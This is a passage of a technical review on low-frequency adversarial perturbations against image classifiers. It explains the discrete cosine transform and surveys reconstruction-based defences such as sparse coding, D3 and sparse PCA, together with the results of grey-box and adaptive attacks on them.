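# Low-frequency adversarial perturbations and defences that reconstruct the image

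## Spatial frequency, adversarial images and the rebuild-then-classify pipeline

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a classifier, a program that names what a picture shows, give a wrong answer. The changed image usually looks the same to a person. Some defences encode the incoming image in a representation learned from ordinary images, rebuild the image from it, and pass only the rebuilt version to the classifier. Rebuilding often removes perturbations that don't resemble anything in ordinary images. These reconstruction-based defences work best against fine-grained noise. Low-frequency perturbations consist only of patterns that vary gradually across the image, such as smooth patches of colour or brightness. They look much more like image content, so more of the perturbation tends to survive the rebuilding.

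### Perturbations, size limits and access

Here $x$ is an image, represented as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ is the perturbation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines $x+\delta$ as an adversarial example if it is close to $x$ under some distance measure and the classifier's answer for it differs from the true label. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong answer, which is much harder to achieve on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

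For an untargeted attack, the attacker's problem is usually

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\le\epsilon .$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $y$ the true label, $L$ a loss that grows as the answer gets worse, and $\epsilon$ the size limit. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the loss grows fastest and pulls the result back inside the limit.

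Two measures of size dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_k \delta_k^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_k |\delta_k| .$$

The l2 size adds up the change over the whole image. The l-infinity size is the largest change to any single colour value. A common l-infinity limit for CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, is 0.031, or about eight of the 256 brightness levels. In the NeurIPS 2017 attack-and-defence competition, the limit was 16/255 on ImageNet pictures.

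Neither number depends on where in the image the changes lie. Scattering the pixels of a soft grey smudge at random turns it into noise but leaves both sizes the same, so perturbations of equal size can differ in visibility. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) found in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* that, at the competition's limit of 16/255, their low-frequency perturbations were perceptible while unrestricted ones were not. Comparing smooth and noisy attacks at equal l-infinity size therefore allows the smooth attack a more visible change.

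Results also depend heavily on what the attacker knows. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system and "black-box" for one with little or none, who may still be able to send in queries and read the answers. Everything between is grey-box, which in NIST's usage covers a wide range of cases. For defences with a preprocessing step, Sharma and colleagues draw the line more sharply, and their version is the useful one for rebuilt images:

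- In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on the very system under attack, rebuilding step included.
- In a grey-box attack, the attacker has the classifier but not the step in front of it. The perturbation comes from the bare classifier and then meets the defended one.
- In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither.

Two black-box results may not be comparable. The black-box attacker of Sharma and colleagues builds the perturbation on another model, without querying the target, and hopes that it transfers. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018), the attacker may query the target thousands of times. Grey-box tests tend to make a defence look stronger than it is, because the perturbation is computed without taking the reconstruction into account.

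Researchers report the outcome as either attack success rate, the share of test images on which the attack changes the answer as intended, or robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the classifier still gets right.

### Spatial frequency and the cosine transform

As a viewer backs away from a painting, fine details such as brushstrokes and eyelashes disappear first, while the broad arrangement of light and dark stays visible from across the room. The details have high spatial frequencies and the broad arrangement has low ones. *Spatial Frequency Integration During Active Perception* (Brady and Oliva, 2012) used this effect to build hybrid faces, which combine the coarse pattern of one facial expression with the fine detail of another. Observers report the fine face from close up and the coarse one from several metres away, although both are always in the picture.

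Frequency here means how often a pattern of light and dark repeats across the image. Any image is a sum of striped gratings, some broad and some fine, and the mathematics consists of finding how much of each grating the image contains. For attacks on classifiers the usual tool is the discrete cosine transform (DCT), on which the JPEG image format also relies. Take one colour channel $X$ of a square image, $d$ pixels on a side, and number rows and columns from 0. The building block is a cosine wave,

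$$\phi(i,j)=\cos\!\left[\frac{\pi}{d}\left(i+\tfrac12\right)j\right],$$

where $i$ is the position along a row or column and $j$ the frequency. For $j=0$ the wave is flat. For $j=1$ it makes half a cycle from one edge of the image to the other, and in general it makes $j$ half-cycles, so its period is $2d/j$ pixels. The transform multiplies the image by every combination of a vertical and a horizontal wave and sums. With $m$ for the row, $n$ for the column, and $p$ and $q$ for the vertical and horizontal frequency, the coefficients are

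$$V_{p,q}=\sum_{m=0}^{d-1}\sum_{n=0}^{d-1}X_{m,n}\;N_p\,\phi(m,p)\;N_q\,\phi(n,q),$$

with $N_0=\sqrt{1/d}$ and $N_j=\sqrt{2/d}$ for every other $j$. The inverse adds the waves back together, each weighted by its coefficient:

$$X_{m,n}=\sum_{p=0}^{d-1}\sum_{q=0}^{d-1}V_{p,q}\;N_p\,\phi(m,p)\;N_q\,\phi(n,q).$$

The result $V$ is a grid of the same size as the image and contains the same information. Its top-left entry is the average brightness times $d$. Entries near that corner correspond to slow waves, and those at the bottom right correspond to the fastest. For a colour image, the transform runs on each channel separately.

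The factors $N_j$ make the transform length-preserving, so the squared coefficients have the same sum as the squared pixel values. This sum is the image's energy, and the coefficients show what share of it each frequency holds. An l2 limit is also the same in pixels and in coefficients. This does not hold for l-infinity, because a single coefficient of size $a$ spreads over the entire image and changes no pixel by more than $2a/d$.

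The better-known Fourier transform gives two numbers for each wave, an amplitude for its strength and a phase for its position. *PhaseCLIP* (2026), a paper on classifying satellite and aerial images, explains that the phase determines where edges and objects appear. The DCT fixes the position of every wave in advance, so it needs only one signed number for each.

With this in hand, a low-frequency perturbation is easy to define. Transform any perturbation, keep a square block of coefficients in the top-left corner, set all the others to zero, and transform back. Sharma and colleagues write the operation as

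$$\mathrm{FreqMask}(\delta)=\mathrm{IDCT}\big(\mathrm{Mask}(\mathrm{DCT}(\delta))\big),$$

where IDCT is the inverse transform and the mask is a grid of ones and zeros. Other masks pick out the middle or high frequencies, or a random selection, and those make useful controls. If a low-frequency attack did well merely because it searched a smaller space, a random mask of the same size should do equally well.

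Guo and colleagues describe the block by a ratio $r$, the fraction of frequencies kept in each direction. A 224-by-224 colour image has $3\times224\times224=150{,}528$ numbers. At $r=1/8$ the block is 28 by 28, which leaves $3\times28\times28=2{,}352$ numbers, or 1/64 of the total. The fastest remaining wave has $j=27$, with a period of $448/27$, or about 16.6 pixels, along a row or column. Without the mask, the fastest wave alternates between light and dark at almost every pixel.

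| Ratio $r$ | Block per channel | Numbers left | Shortest period along a row (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 2.0 |
| 1/8 | 28 × 28 | 2,352 | 16.6 |
| 1/16 | 14 × 14 | 588 | 34.5 |
| 1/32 | 7 × 7 | 147 | 74.7 |

Guo and colleagues showed that adversarial perturbations are plentiful even at $r=1/8$. Which frequencies count as low depends on image size. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a wave with a period of 16 pixels fits only twice across, and $r=1/8$ leaves just 48 coefficients. Sharma and colleagues found that their ImageNet results did not carry over to CIFAR-10, which they attributed to the narrow range of frequencies in such small pictures. Many defence papers report only on CIFAR-10, which limits what their results can show about smooth attacks on full-sized photographs.

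### Where the energy of natural images lies

Photographs hold most of their energy at low frequencies, and so does even a hard edge. In a row of eight pixels, four black followed by four white, the average brightness and the slowest wave together account for 91% of the energy, and the faster waves only sharpen the step.

Across many photographs, the power at frequency $f$ falls roughly as $1/f^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ near 2, so doubling the frequency cuts the power to about a quarter. In Sander Dieleman's *Diffusion is spectral autoregression* (2024), a fit to a set of ImageNet photographs gave an exponent of 2.454. Dieleman attributes the steeper fall to the many pictures of man-made objects, which have smooth surfaces and little fine texture. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (2023) reports a similar concentration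 at low frequencies in the DCT coefficients of several image collections, with the highest-frequency coefficients close to negligible. Random Gaussian noise, by contrast, has the same average power at every frequency.

If the $1/f^2$ law held exactly on a 224-by-224-pixel image, the 28-by-28 block would hold roughly 70% of the image's energy, excluding average brightness. With Dieleman's exponent, it would hold about 90%. The same block would hold 1.6% of the energy of pure noise.

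Ordinary adversarial perturbations resemble noise more than photographs in how their energy is spread across frequencies. Zhang, Jung and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Suppressing High-frequency Components*, compared 5,000 images from a contest with PGD perturbations of the same images. The clean images had most of their energy at low frequencies, whereas the perturbations had theirs spread almost evenly over the whole range. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar. This difference makes filtering or rebuilding an image look promising, because a defender can discard most of the coefficients and remove nearly all of the attack while losing a modest part of the photograph. But the even spread is a property of the perturbations PGD finds when its search isn't directed towards particular frequencies. An attacker who restricts the search to the low-frequency 28-by-28 block produces a perturbation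 with all its energy in the part the defender wants to keep.

The defender can hardly discard the low frequencies as well, because they carry too much of what identifies the object. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin and colleagues trained and tested models on ImageNet pictures blurred until little remained above the lowest frequencies and the images looked like simple globs of colour. Accuracy stayed above 30%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

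### The pipeline and its two demands

A reconstruction-based defence has four stages:

$$x\;\longrightarrow\; z=E(x)\;\longrightarrow\;\hat{x}=D(z)\;\longrightarrow\; f(\hat{x}).$$

An encoder $E$ turns the input $x$ into an internal description $z$. A decoder $D$ rebuilds an image $\hat{x}$ from $z$, and the classifier $f$ takes only $\hat{x}$ as input. Athalye and colleagues treat the encoder and decoder as a single preprocessor $g$ and write the defended classifier as $f(g(x))$, where $g(x)\approx x$.

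The designs differ mainly in $z$. In sparse coding, $z$ is a short list of weighted atoms, which are small image patterns from a learned dictionary. In an autoencoder, $z$ is a compact vector called the latent representation. One neural network compresses the image into this vector, and a second, trained together with the first, reconstructs the image from it. Other defences rebuild the image with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images. Researchers call this purification. The most common choice is now a diffusion model, which is trained to remove Gaussian noise step by step. The defender adds some noise to the input, and the model removes it, ideally along with the perturbation.

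In any design, $g$ must keep what identifies the object, so that $f(g(x))$ is still right on clean images, and remove the attack, so that $g(x+\delta)$ is close to $g(x)$. Each requirement is trivial to meet alone. Returning the input unchanged meets the first, and returning the same grey square for every input meets the second. To meet both, $g$ needs some property that differs between image content and perturbation. For noise-like perturbations, frequency is such a property, even in designs that never compute it explicitly.

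The defence that Zhang and colleagues built is the simplest case because it learns no representation. It takes the image's Fourier transform, keeps a square of low frequencies, sets the rest to zero and transforms back. Shrinking the square raised robustness but lowered accuracy on clean images. The contest scored a defence by the average l2 size of the perturbations it withstood, counting zero for each wrong answer. The filter alone raised the score from 2.0 to 15.0, compared with 10.0 for adversarial training (training the classifier on attacked images as well as clean ones), and combining the two gave 19.1. However, the contest used black-box attacks, and an attacker who knew about the filter would have had no reason to perturb the frequencies it deletes.

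### Attacks on the whole pipeline

In an adaptive attack, the attacker targets a particular defence and includes it in the calculation. NIST counts such attacks as white-box. For the pipeline above, the attacker maximises $L(f(g(x+\delta)),y)$, whereas a grey-box attacker would maximise $L(f(x+\delta),y)$ and hope that the perturbation still works after $g$ reconstructs the image.

PGD needs a gradient, and a rebuilding step often has no usable one. A sparse coder picks a handful of atoms, and the choice jumps abruptly as the input changes. A diffusion purifier draws fresh noise on every run, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. For a while, obstacles like these looked like robustness. Athalye and colleagues developed two tools to get round them, which have since become standard:

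- Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence forwards but, when computing the gradient, substitutes a smooth approximation for the step that has none; since $g(x)\approx x$, the approximation can often be the identity function, as if the step were not there.
- Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which they adapted from earlier work on randomly transformed images, averages the gradient over many draws of the defence's randomness:

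$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[f_r(x)\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f_{r_i}(x).$$

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on broken or missing gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one in part. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of defence papers that included adaptive attacks of their own then rose from close to zero in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen recent defences they attacked, although almost all had come with an adaptive evaluation. Often the original evaluators had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without fitting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate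 the work of fitting an attack to a defence, so a paper's claim to have used an adaptive attack is weak evidence until the reader knows what the attack did.

Readers can partly check a defence's evaluation from the reported numbers alone. Athalye and colleagues point out that a white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box one, since the attacker can ignore the extra knowledge. Attack success should also rise with the size limit on the perturbation and reach 100% when there is no limit. If a paper's results break these rules, its attack was probably too weak to measure the defence.

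A low-frequency attack does not fit neatly into this scheme. The attacker does not need gradients through $g$ or knowledge of its weights, and only has to assume that a defence will generally remove fine noise and keep smooth content. This is much less than a full adaptive attack requires, and grey-box and black-box attackers can assume it too.

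## How sparse-coding defences rebuild an image

A dictionary of small patterns, called atoms, is the easiest learned representation to inspect because each atom is an image. Three research groups published defences built on such dictionaries between 2018 and 2021, and a fourth tested a simpler related method in 2025.

### Dictionaries and sparse codes

A dictionary $D$ is a matrix with one atom in each column. To describe a patch $x$, sparse coding looks for a list of weights $z$, most of them zero, for which $Dz$ is close to $x$. The standard way to find the weights is to minimise

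$$\tfrac12\|x-Dz\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1,\qquad \|z\|_1=\sum_i|z_i| .$$

The first term measures how far the rebuilt patch is from the original. The second, the l1 penalty, adds $\lambda$ for each unit of weight, so an atom gets a nonzero weight only if it reduces the first term by more than it increases the second.

If the atoms are perpendicular to each other and have length one, there is a direct solution. Take the inner product $a_i$ of the patch with each atom and move it towards zero by $\lambda$:

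$$z_i=\operatorname{sign}(a_i)\,\max(|a_i|-\lambda,\,0).$$

With $\lambda=0.2$, inner products of 0.9, −0.5 and 0.1 become 0.7, −0.3 and 0. This operation is called soft thresholding. Most useful dictionaries are overcomplete, meaning they have more atoms than a patch has numbers. Their atoms overlap, so the solver has to alternate many times between a small step that improves the fit and soft thresholding. Learning the dictionary uses the same objective, summed over many clean patches and minimised over the atoms as well as the weights.

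### Patches rebuilt from other photographs

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Shrivastava and Tuzel (2018), in *Divide, Denoise, and Defend against Adversarial Attacks*, take their atoms straight from photographs. Their algorithm, D3, cuts the input into patches, typically 16 pixels wide, with an overlap of 75%, so a new patch starts every four pixels. It then treats each patch separately:

1. Compute the inner product of the patch with every atom in a first dictionary, and pick the atom for which it is largest in absolute value.
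2. Add that atom, multiplied by the inner product, to the rebuilt patch, and subtract the same amount from the input patch.
3. Repeat on the remainder with a second dictionary, then a third, until the rebuilt patch contains $\kappa$ atoms.

When $\kappa$ is four or five, D3 rebuilds each 256-pixel patch as a sum of four or five patterns. The procedure has no $\lambda$ because $\kappa$ sets the sparsity directly. D3 then averages the overlapping patches and passes the result to a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that D3's designers had fine-tuned on rebuilt clean images.

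Each dictionary has 10,000 or 40,000 atoms. To fill the first one, the algorithm samples patches from training images, favouring places where the classifier's output is most sensitive to the pixels. It admits a patch only if the existing atoms leave more than 85% of its length unexplained, so each new atom lies at least 58 degrees from the existing ones. The later dictionaries contain remainders from this process instead of whole patches. The wide spacing makes it more likely that a clean patch and its attacked version are matched to the same atom, in which case much of the perturbation disappears.

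The designers justify the defence by counting dimensions. Near any given image, the choice of atoms stays the same, so the output can move in only $\kappa$ directions per patch instead of $P^2$, where $P$ is the patch width. Under ideal conditions and without overlap between patches, the theory they cite predicts that an attacker needs a perturbation larger by a factor of $P/\sqrt{\kappa}$, which is 8 for $P=16$ and $\kappa=4$. This estimate depends only on the number of remaining directions, so it is the same for smooth and noisy perturbations.

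### Sixty-four filters, chosen by an autoencoder

Sun, Tsai and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Defense by Stratified Convolutional Sparse Coding*, get by with far fewer atoms. They use 64 learned filters, each 8 pixels wide, which can appear anywhere in the image. The filters and weights come from

$$\min_{h,z}\;\frac12\sum_{c=1}^{C}\|x_c-\hat{x}_c\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{K}\|z_i\|_1
\quad\text{with}\quad \hat{x}_c=\sum_{i=1}^{K}h_{i,c}\otimes z_i,\quad \|h_{i,c}\|_2^2=1 .$$

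Here $c$ indexes the colour channels, $h_{i,c}$ is filter $i$ in channel $c$, and $K=64$. The feature map $z_i$ is a grid of weights, mostly zero, that gives the strength of filter $i$ at each position. The symbol $\otimes$ denotes convolution, which places a copy of the filter at each position, scales it by the weight there, and adds up the copies. The length of the filters is fixed because otherwise the solver could reduce the penalty by making the filters large and the weights small. The default $\lambda$ is 0.2.

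Sixty-four filters can't rebuild every kind of photograph well, so the "stratified" design sorts images into groups, four for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, each with its own small dictionary. An incoming picture is shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and passed through a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to restore clean images from noisy ones. The defence compares the picture's latent representation with those of the training images and assigns it to a group by a nearest-neighbour vote. It then solves for the feature maps with that group's filters and adds up the resulting copies of the filters to get the rebuilt image. The autoencoder is used only to choose the dictionary.

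The last step is to train a new classifier on rebuilt versions of the clean training images, so that it learns to recognise objects in the slightly blurred pictures it will receive in use.

### Keeping only the signs

In both designs, the weight of a chosen atom can take any value, so an attacker can still alter the weights of atoms already in use. In *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations*, Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2020) try to prevent this by keeping only the plus or minus sign of each weight.

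For CIFAR-10 they use colour patches 4 pixels wide, which contain 48 numbers each, and a dictionary of 500 atoms. They learn the atoms with the l1 objective but don't solve it for new images. Instead, the encoder computes all 500 inner products for a patch and keeps the 50 largest in absolute value. It drops each of those with probability 0.95, which leaves two or three on average. What remains then passes through

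$$\hat{a}_l=\begin{cases}\operatorname{sign}(a_l)\,\|d_l\|_1 & \text{if } |a_l|\ge \beta\,\epsilon\,\|d_l\|_1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $d_l$ is the atom, $a_l$ its inner product with the patch, $\epsilon$ the attacker's l-infinity limit, and $\beta=3$. The factor $\|d_l\|_1$ is a fixed number for each atom, so the output contains no information about $a_l$ beyond its sign.

The threshold comes from a short calculation. If no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, then

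$$|d_l\cdot\delta|\;\le\;\sum_k|d_{l,k}|\,|\delta_k|\;\le\;\epsilon\,\|d_l\|_1 ,$$

so a coefficient that passes the threshold is at least three times larger than any change the attacker can make to it, and its sign can't flip. For an atom with 48 equal entries and length one, $\|d_l\|_1$ is about 6.9. At $\epsilon=8/255$ the largest possible change is then 0.22 and the threshold is 0.65. Coefficients near the threshold remain exposed, because the attacker can push them across it in either direction and can also alter which ones rank among the top 50.

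A small three-layer network decodes the signs into an array of the same shape as the original image, and a classifier labels that array. The designers train the decoder and classifier together, only to predict the correct labels, so the decoded array need not look like the input and is only loosely a reconstruction. They also built a variant whose decoder is trained to reproduce the image, which proved important for the attacks. At test time the defence averages the outputs of ten random runs.

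A year later, the same group removed the random dropping. *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2021) keeps the 15 largest coefficients of each patch, and its defence is otherwise much the same.

### Sparse principal components

In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) apply sparsity to the patterns instead of the weights. They start from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of training images varies most. Ordinary components involve nearly every pixel, but in the sparse version each component may use only a few. For the handwritten digits of the MNIST collection, the limit is about 5%, or 39 of the 784 pixels.

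This design flattens the image into a list, subtracts the mean, and multiplies the result by a matrix $W$ that has a component in each row. This single multiplication produces 100 to 200 numbers, which a small neural network classifies directly. The design has no decoder and doesn't rebuild the image, so it shares only the first half of the pipeline with the others.

Its simplicity allows a proof. Suppose the classifier is linear and answers with the sign of $u^{\top}Wx+b$, and let $m$ be the distance of this score from zero on the correct side. By the same inequality as above, no perturbation with l-infinity size up to $\epsilon$ can change the answer if

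$$m>\epsilon\,\|W^{\top}u\|_1 .$$

Sparse components tend to make the right-hand side smaller. A component of length one has an l1 norm of 28 if it is spread evenly over 784 pixels, but only about 6.2 if it is spread evenly over 39, so the attacker can move the sparser component far less.

Steunou and colleagues claim a similar gain for l2 attacks, but the claim doesn't follow from their definitions. With ordinary components, the projection never lengthens a perturbation, because the components are perpendicular and of length one. Sparse components of length one need not be perpendicular, and when they aren't, the projection can lengthen some perturbations. The experiments also use a non-linear network, to which the exact guarantee doesn't apply.

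### What the designers assume about frequency

Sun and colleagues give two reasons why their defence should resist gradient-based attacks. The first is that its gradient is hard to obtain, but Athalye and colleagues had already shown that year that this offers little protection. The second is that existing attacks of this kind "often introduce high-frequency perturbations", which the defence can filter out because a small dictionary with a sparsity penalty learns filters that "tend to be quite smooth".

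The evidence for smoothness is a set of pictures of the filters. The paper doesn't measure how the attacks' energy is distributed across frequencies. The even spread that Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 is broadly compatible with the claim, since most of the frequencies in an image are high. As worded, the claim is about the attacks in use at the time. None of the attacks in the paper restricted the perturbation to particular frequencies, so its experiments don't test what happens when an attacker deliberately chooses smooth patterns. Steunou and colleagues rely on a similar observation seven years later, describing the l-infinity perturbations in their example pictures as high-frequency noise across the whole image.

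Based on this premise, Sun and colleagues also warn that "having too many filters may cause extra filters to learn high frequency components", which would let the defence rebuild almost any patch, including the perturbation. They make this criticism of D3 in particular, which uses tens of thousands of atoms.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, by contrast, worry about losing fine detail. They reject simpler projections such as PCA for ImageNet because these usually remove high-frequency detail that a classifier needs to tell 1,000 classes apart. The two groups disagree about how much fine detail to keep, but both designs have to keep the coarse content.

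### Dictionary size and sparsity

The D3 experiments show the trade-off most clearly. The figures below are ImageNet accuracies from a grey-box test, in which perturbations were computed on the fine-tuned classifier. DeepFool searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) solves an optimisation problem that weighs the perturbation's size against its effect. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues scaled every perturbation so that its l2 norm was 6% of the image's.

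| Atoms per dictionary | Atoms per patch | No attack | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 5 | 71.8% | 58.7% | 57.9% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 70.8% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 69.0% | 64.4% | 64.5% |

Moving from the largest setting to the smallest lowers accuracy by 2.8 points on clean images and raises it by about six under attack. With very few atoms per patch, however, the rebuilt picture is too crude for the classifier, and accuracy is low with or without an attack. As the number of atoms rises, accuracy under attack improves, then falls once the atoms begin to reproduce the perturbation. Against DeepFool, accuracy was highest with four atoms per patch.

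The amount of detail a defence can discard without losing much accuracy depends on the task. With only 50 ImageNet classes, the smallest setting scored 93.2% on clean images and 89.7% under the grey-box DeepFool attack.

In the stratified design, $\lambda$ and the number of filters each have the same effect as before. Sun and colleagues report that a larger $\lambda$ gives blurrier pictures, lowers clean accuracy and narrows the gap between clean and attacked images. Increasing the number of filters from 16 to 128 raises accuracy on clean images and lowers it on attacked ones. The width of the filters made little difference. Blur is a loss of high frequencies, so a larger $\lambda$ removes more of a noisy perturbation but leaves a smooth one comparatively intact.

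The best $\lambda$ also depends on the damage to the image. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Adaptive Convolutional Sparse Coding via Information Bottleneck for Robust Visual Representation*, built sparse-coding layers into a ResNet-18 classifier and learned a separate $\lambda$ for each layer during training. They then froze the main network and readjusted only the $\lambda$ values on 100 unlabelled, corrupted pictures. The readjusted $\lambda$ rose steadily with the severity of the noise. On CIFAR-10 pictures with Gaussian noise, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 68.3%. Part of this gain may not be specific to adjusting $\lambda$, since merely updating the statistics used to normalise each layer in a comparable network gave nearly the same improvement. They tested only random, fine-grained noise, so it is unknown whether the method would produce a useful $\lambda$ against adversarial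 attacks or smooth corruptions.

### Attacks that ignore the defence

The stratified design does very well against attackers who don't know about it. Sun and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, again with perturbations at 6% of the image's l2 size. They used DeepFool and C&W, as well as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats that step.

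| | No attack | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.1% | 10.7% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Stratified sparse coding | 72.1% | 69.3% | 67.8% | 68.5% | 67.7% |

The defended classifier loses at most 4.4 points to any of the four attacks. The paper describes them as unknown black-box attacks, so the perturbations were computed without using the dictionary.

Some of this success comes from retraining the classifier. On ImageNet-10, which has ten broad classes and was used here with 64-pixel images, an FGSM attack at 8% of the image's size left the undefended classifier with 28.2% accuracy. Rebuilding the attacked images raised the same classifier's accuracy to 57.3%, and using a retrained classifier on the rebuilt images raised it to 75.1%. About 18 of the 47 points gained came from retraining, which also replaced the classifier the attacker had targeted.

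D3's grey-box test is harder in this respect because the attacker has the fine-tuned weights. The two papers' main results are therefore not directly comparable, and Sun and colleagues used D3's black-box figures when they compared their results with D3's.

### Attacks that include the defence

Both 2018 designs fare much worse when the attacker accounts for the rebuilding step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested D3 using BPDA, with the identity function approximating the rebuilding step. DeepFool then cut ImageNet accuracy to 13.0%, and FGSM cut it to 34.4%.

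A randomised version of D3 draws a random fifth of the atoms for each patch and picks one of the two best matches by chance. With 10,000 atoms and four per patch, accuracy rose to 34.3% under DeepFool and was 68.2% on clean images. But the description of the attack does not include expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over the random choices, so part of the improvement may come from noisy gradients. An attacker who used EOT would probably reduce the accuracy again.

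Sun and colleagues found that BPDA reduced the stratified design's accuracy on ImageNet to about 1%, and they say they built the defence for black-box and grey-box attackers. On CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity limit of 0.031, sparse coding combined with adversarial training kept 38% accuracy with one dictionary for all images and 42% with the grouped dictionaries, but the paper doesn't separate their contributions. MagNet and PixelDefend, two earlier defences that rebuild the image with an autoencoder and a generative model respectively, were at 10% and 9%.

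A less prominent experiment in the same paper is more relevant to smooth perturbations. Sun and colleagues let the attacker perturb the sparse coefficients and build the attacked image from the result, so the perturbation consisted entirely of the dictionary's filters. These filters are mostly smooth, so the perturbations probably were too, though the paper reports no spectrum for them. A single FGSM step with a stated l2 size of 0.04 reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 25.2%, whereas an ordinary FGSM attack of the same nominal size left the undefended classifier at 65.2%. Adding adversarial training to the defence raised accuracy to 56.3%.

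The sign-based defence appeared much stronger, but the white-box attack used to test it was too weak by the rule of thumb from Athalye and colleagues. In the 2020 paper, Bakiskan and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 with full knowledge of the system, substituting a smooth function for the quantiser and averaging over the randomness. This reduced accuracy from 80.1% to only 61.3%. Perturbations made for a separate, adversarially trained classifier, with no knowledge of the defence, reduced it to 57.8%.

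The group themselves found a better attack using the variant whose decoder learns to reproduce the image. They treated its encoder and decoder together as the identity and computed perturbations on that system. These perturbations reduced accuracy to 39.5% when transferred to the real defence. The group suggest that a decoder that reproduces the image better shows the attacker how to alter the top coefficients, and this attack did corrupt a larger fraction of patches. Ordinary adversarial training on the same architecture kept 42.1% accuracy.

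Removing the quantiser reduced accuracy under the direct white-box attack from 61.3% to 38.5%. Under the strongest attack on each version, accuracy fell only from 39.5% to 38.0%, so most of the quantiser's apparent benefit seems to have come from blocking the gradient.

On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with pictures 160 pixels wide, the defence kept 65.5% accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255, compared with 53.3% for adversarial training. The group again used the transfer attack built with knowledge of the encoder. They note that the small training set may have lowered the accuracy of adversarial training.

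The 2021 version is easier to evaluate because it has no randomness. Bakiskan and colleagues ran white-box attacks with 100 random starting points and passed gradients through the top 30 coefficients instead of only the 15 the defence keeps. TRADES, in the last row, is a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness.

| CIFAR-10 | No attack | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 0.6 | l1, 30 |
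|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of the top 15 | 85.5% | 37.3% | 60.5% | 47.1% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 42.0% | 52.1% | 20.0% |
| TRADES | 75.2% | 42.9% | 51.4% | 21.2% |

The defence did better than its two rivals against l2 and l1 attacks in these tests, but the rivals had trained only against l-infinity perturbations. Its l-infinity accuracy may still be too high. Increasing the number of starting points from 10 to 100 in an otherwise identical attack lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 38.4%, and nothing indicates that more starting points wouldn't lower it further. One black-box attack, which estimates gradients by changing one pixel at a time, succeeded on only 7% of images. The group correctly concludes that this attack doesn't suit the defence, since single pixels barely affect the signs.

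Sparse PCA avoids these measurement problems because its front end is a plain matrix with an exact gradient. Steunou and colleagues gave white-box attackers access to the whole system, including the projection. On MNIST, under an FGSM attack with an l-infinity size of 0.1, accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse components and fell below 80% with ordinary ones. At 0.2, accuracy was around 70% with sparse components and close to chance with ordinary ones. Stronger iterative attacks widened the gap between the two methods.

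Sparse PCA and ordinary PCA performed about the same against small l2 attacks on MNIST, and sparse PCA did better only against larger ones. It did slightly better against Square Attack, a black-box method that changes random squares of the image and tracks the model's output probabilities. The only other task was distinguishing grey-scale aeroplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10. The results support using sparse components rather than dense ones on simple tasks, but the experiments did not compare sparse PCA with adversarial training or test it on full-sized photographs.

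*Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (Hou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides a stricter test of sparse coding on its own. It uses a ResNet-18 in which a sparse-coding layer replaces every convolutional layer, so the coding takes place inside the classifier rather than in front of it. With a well-chosen $\lambda$, the network correctly classified 33.4% of CIFAR-10 images at the heaviest level of random impulse noise tested. An adaptive PGD attack at 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 0.13%.

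They blame the squared error in the objective, which lets a few large discrepancies dominate the code, and replace part of it with an absolute error:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\|x-Dz\|_2^2+\frac{1-\beta}{2}\|x-Dz\|_1+\lambda\|z\|_1 ,$$

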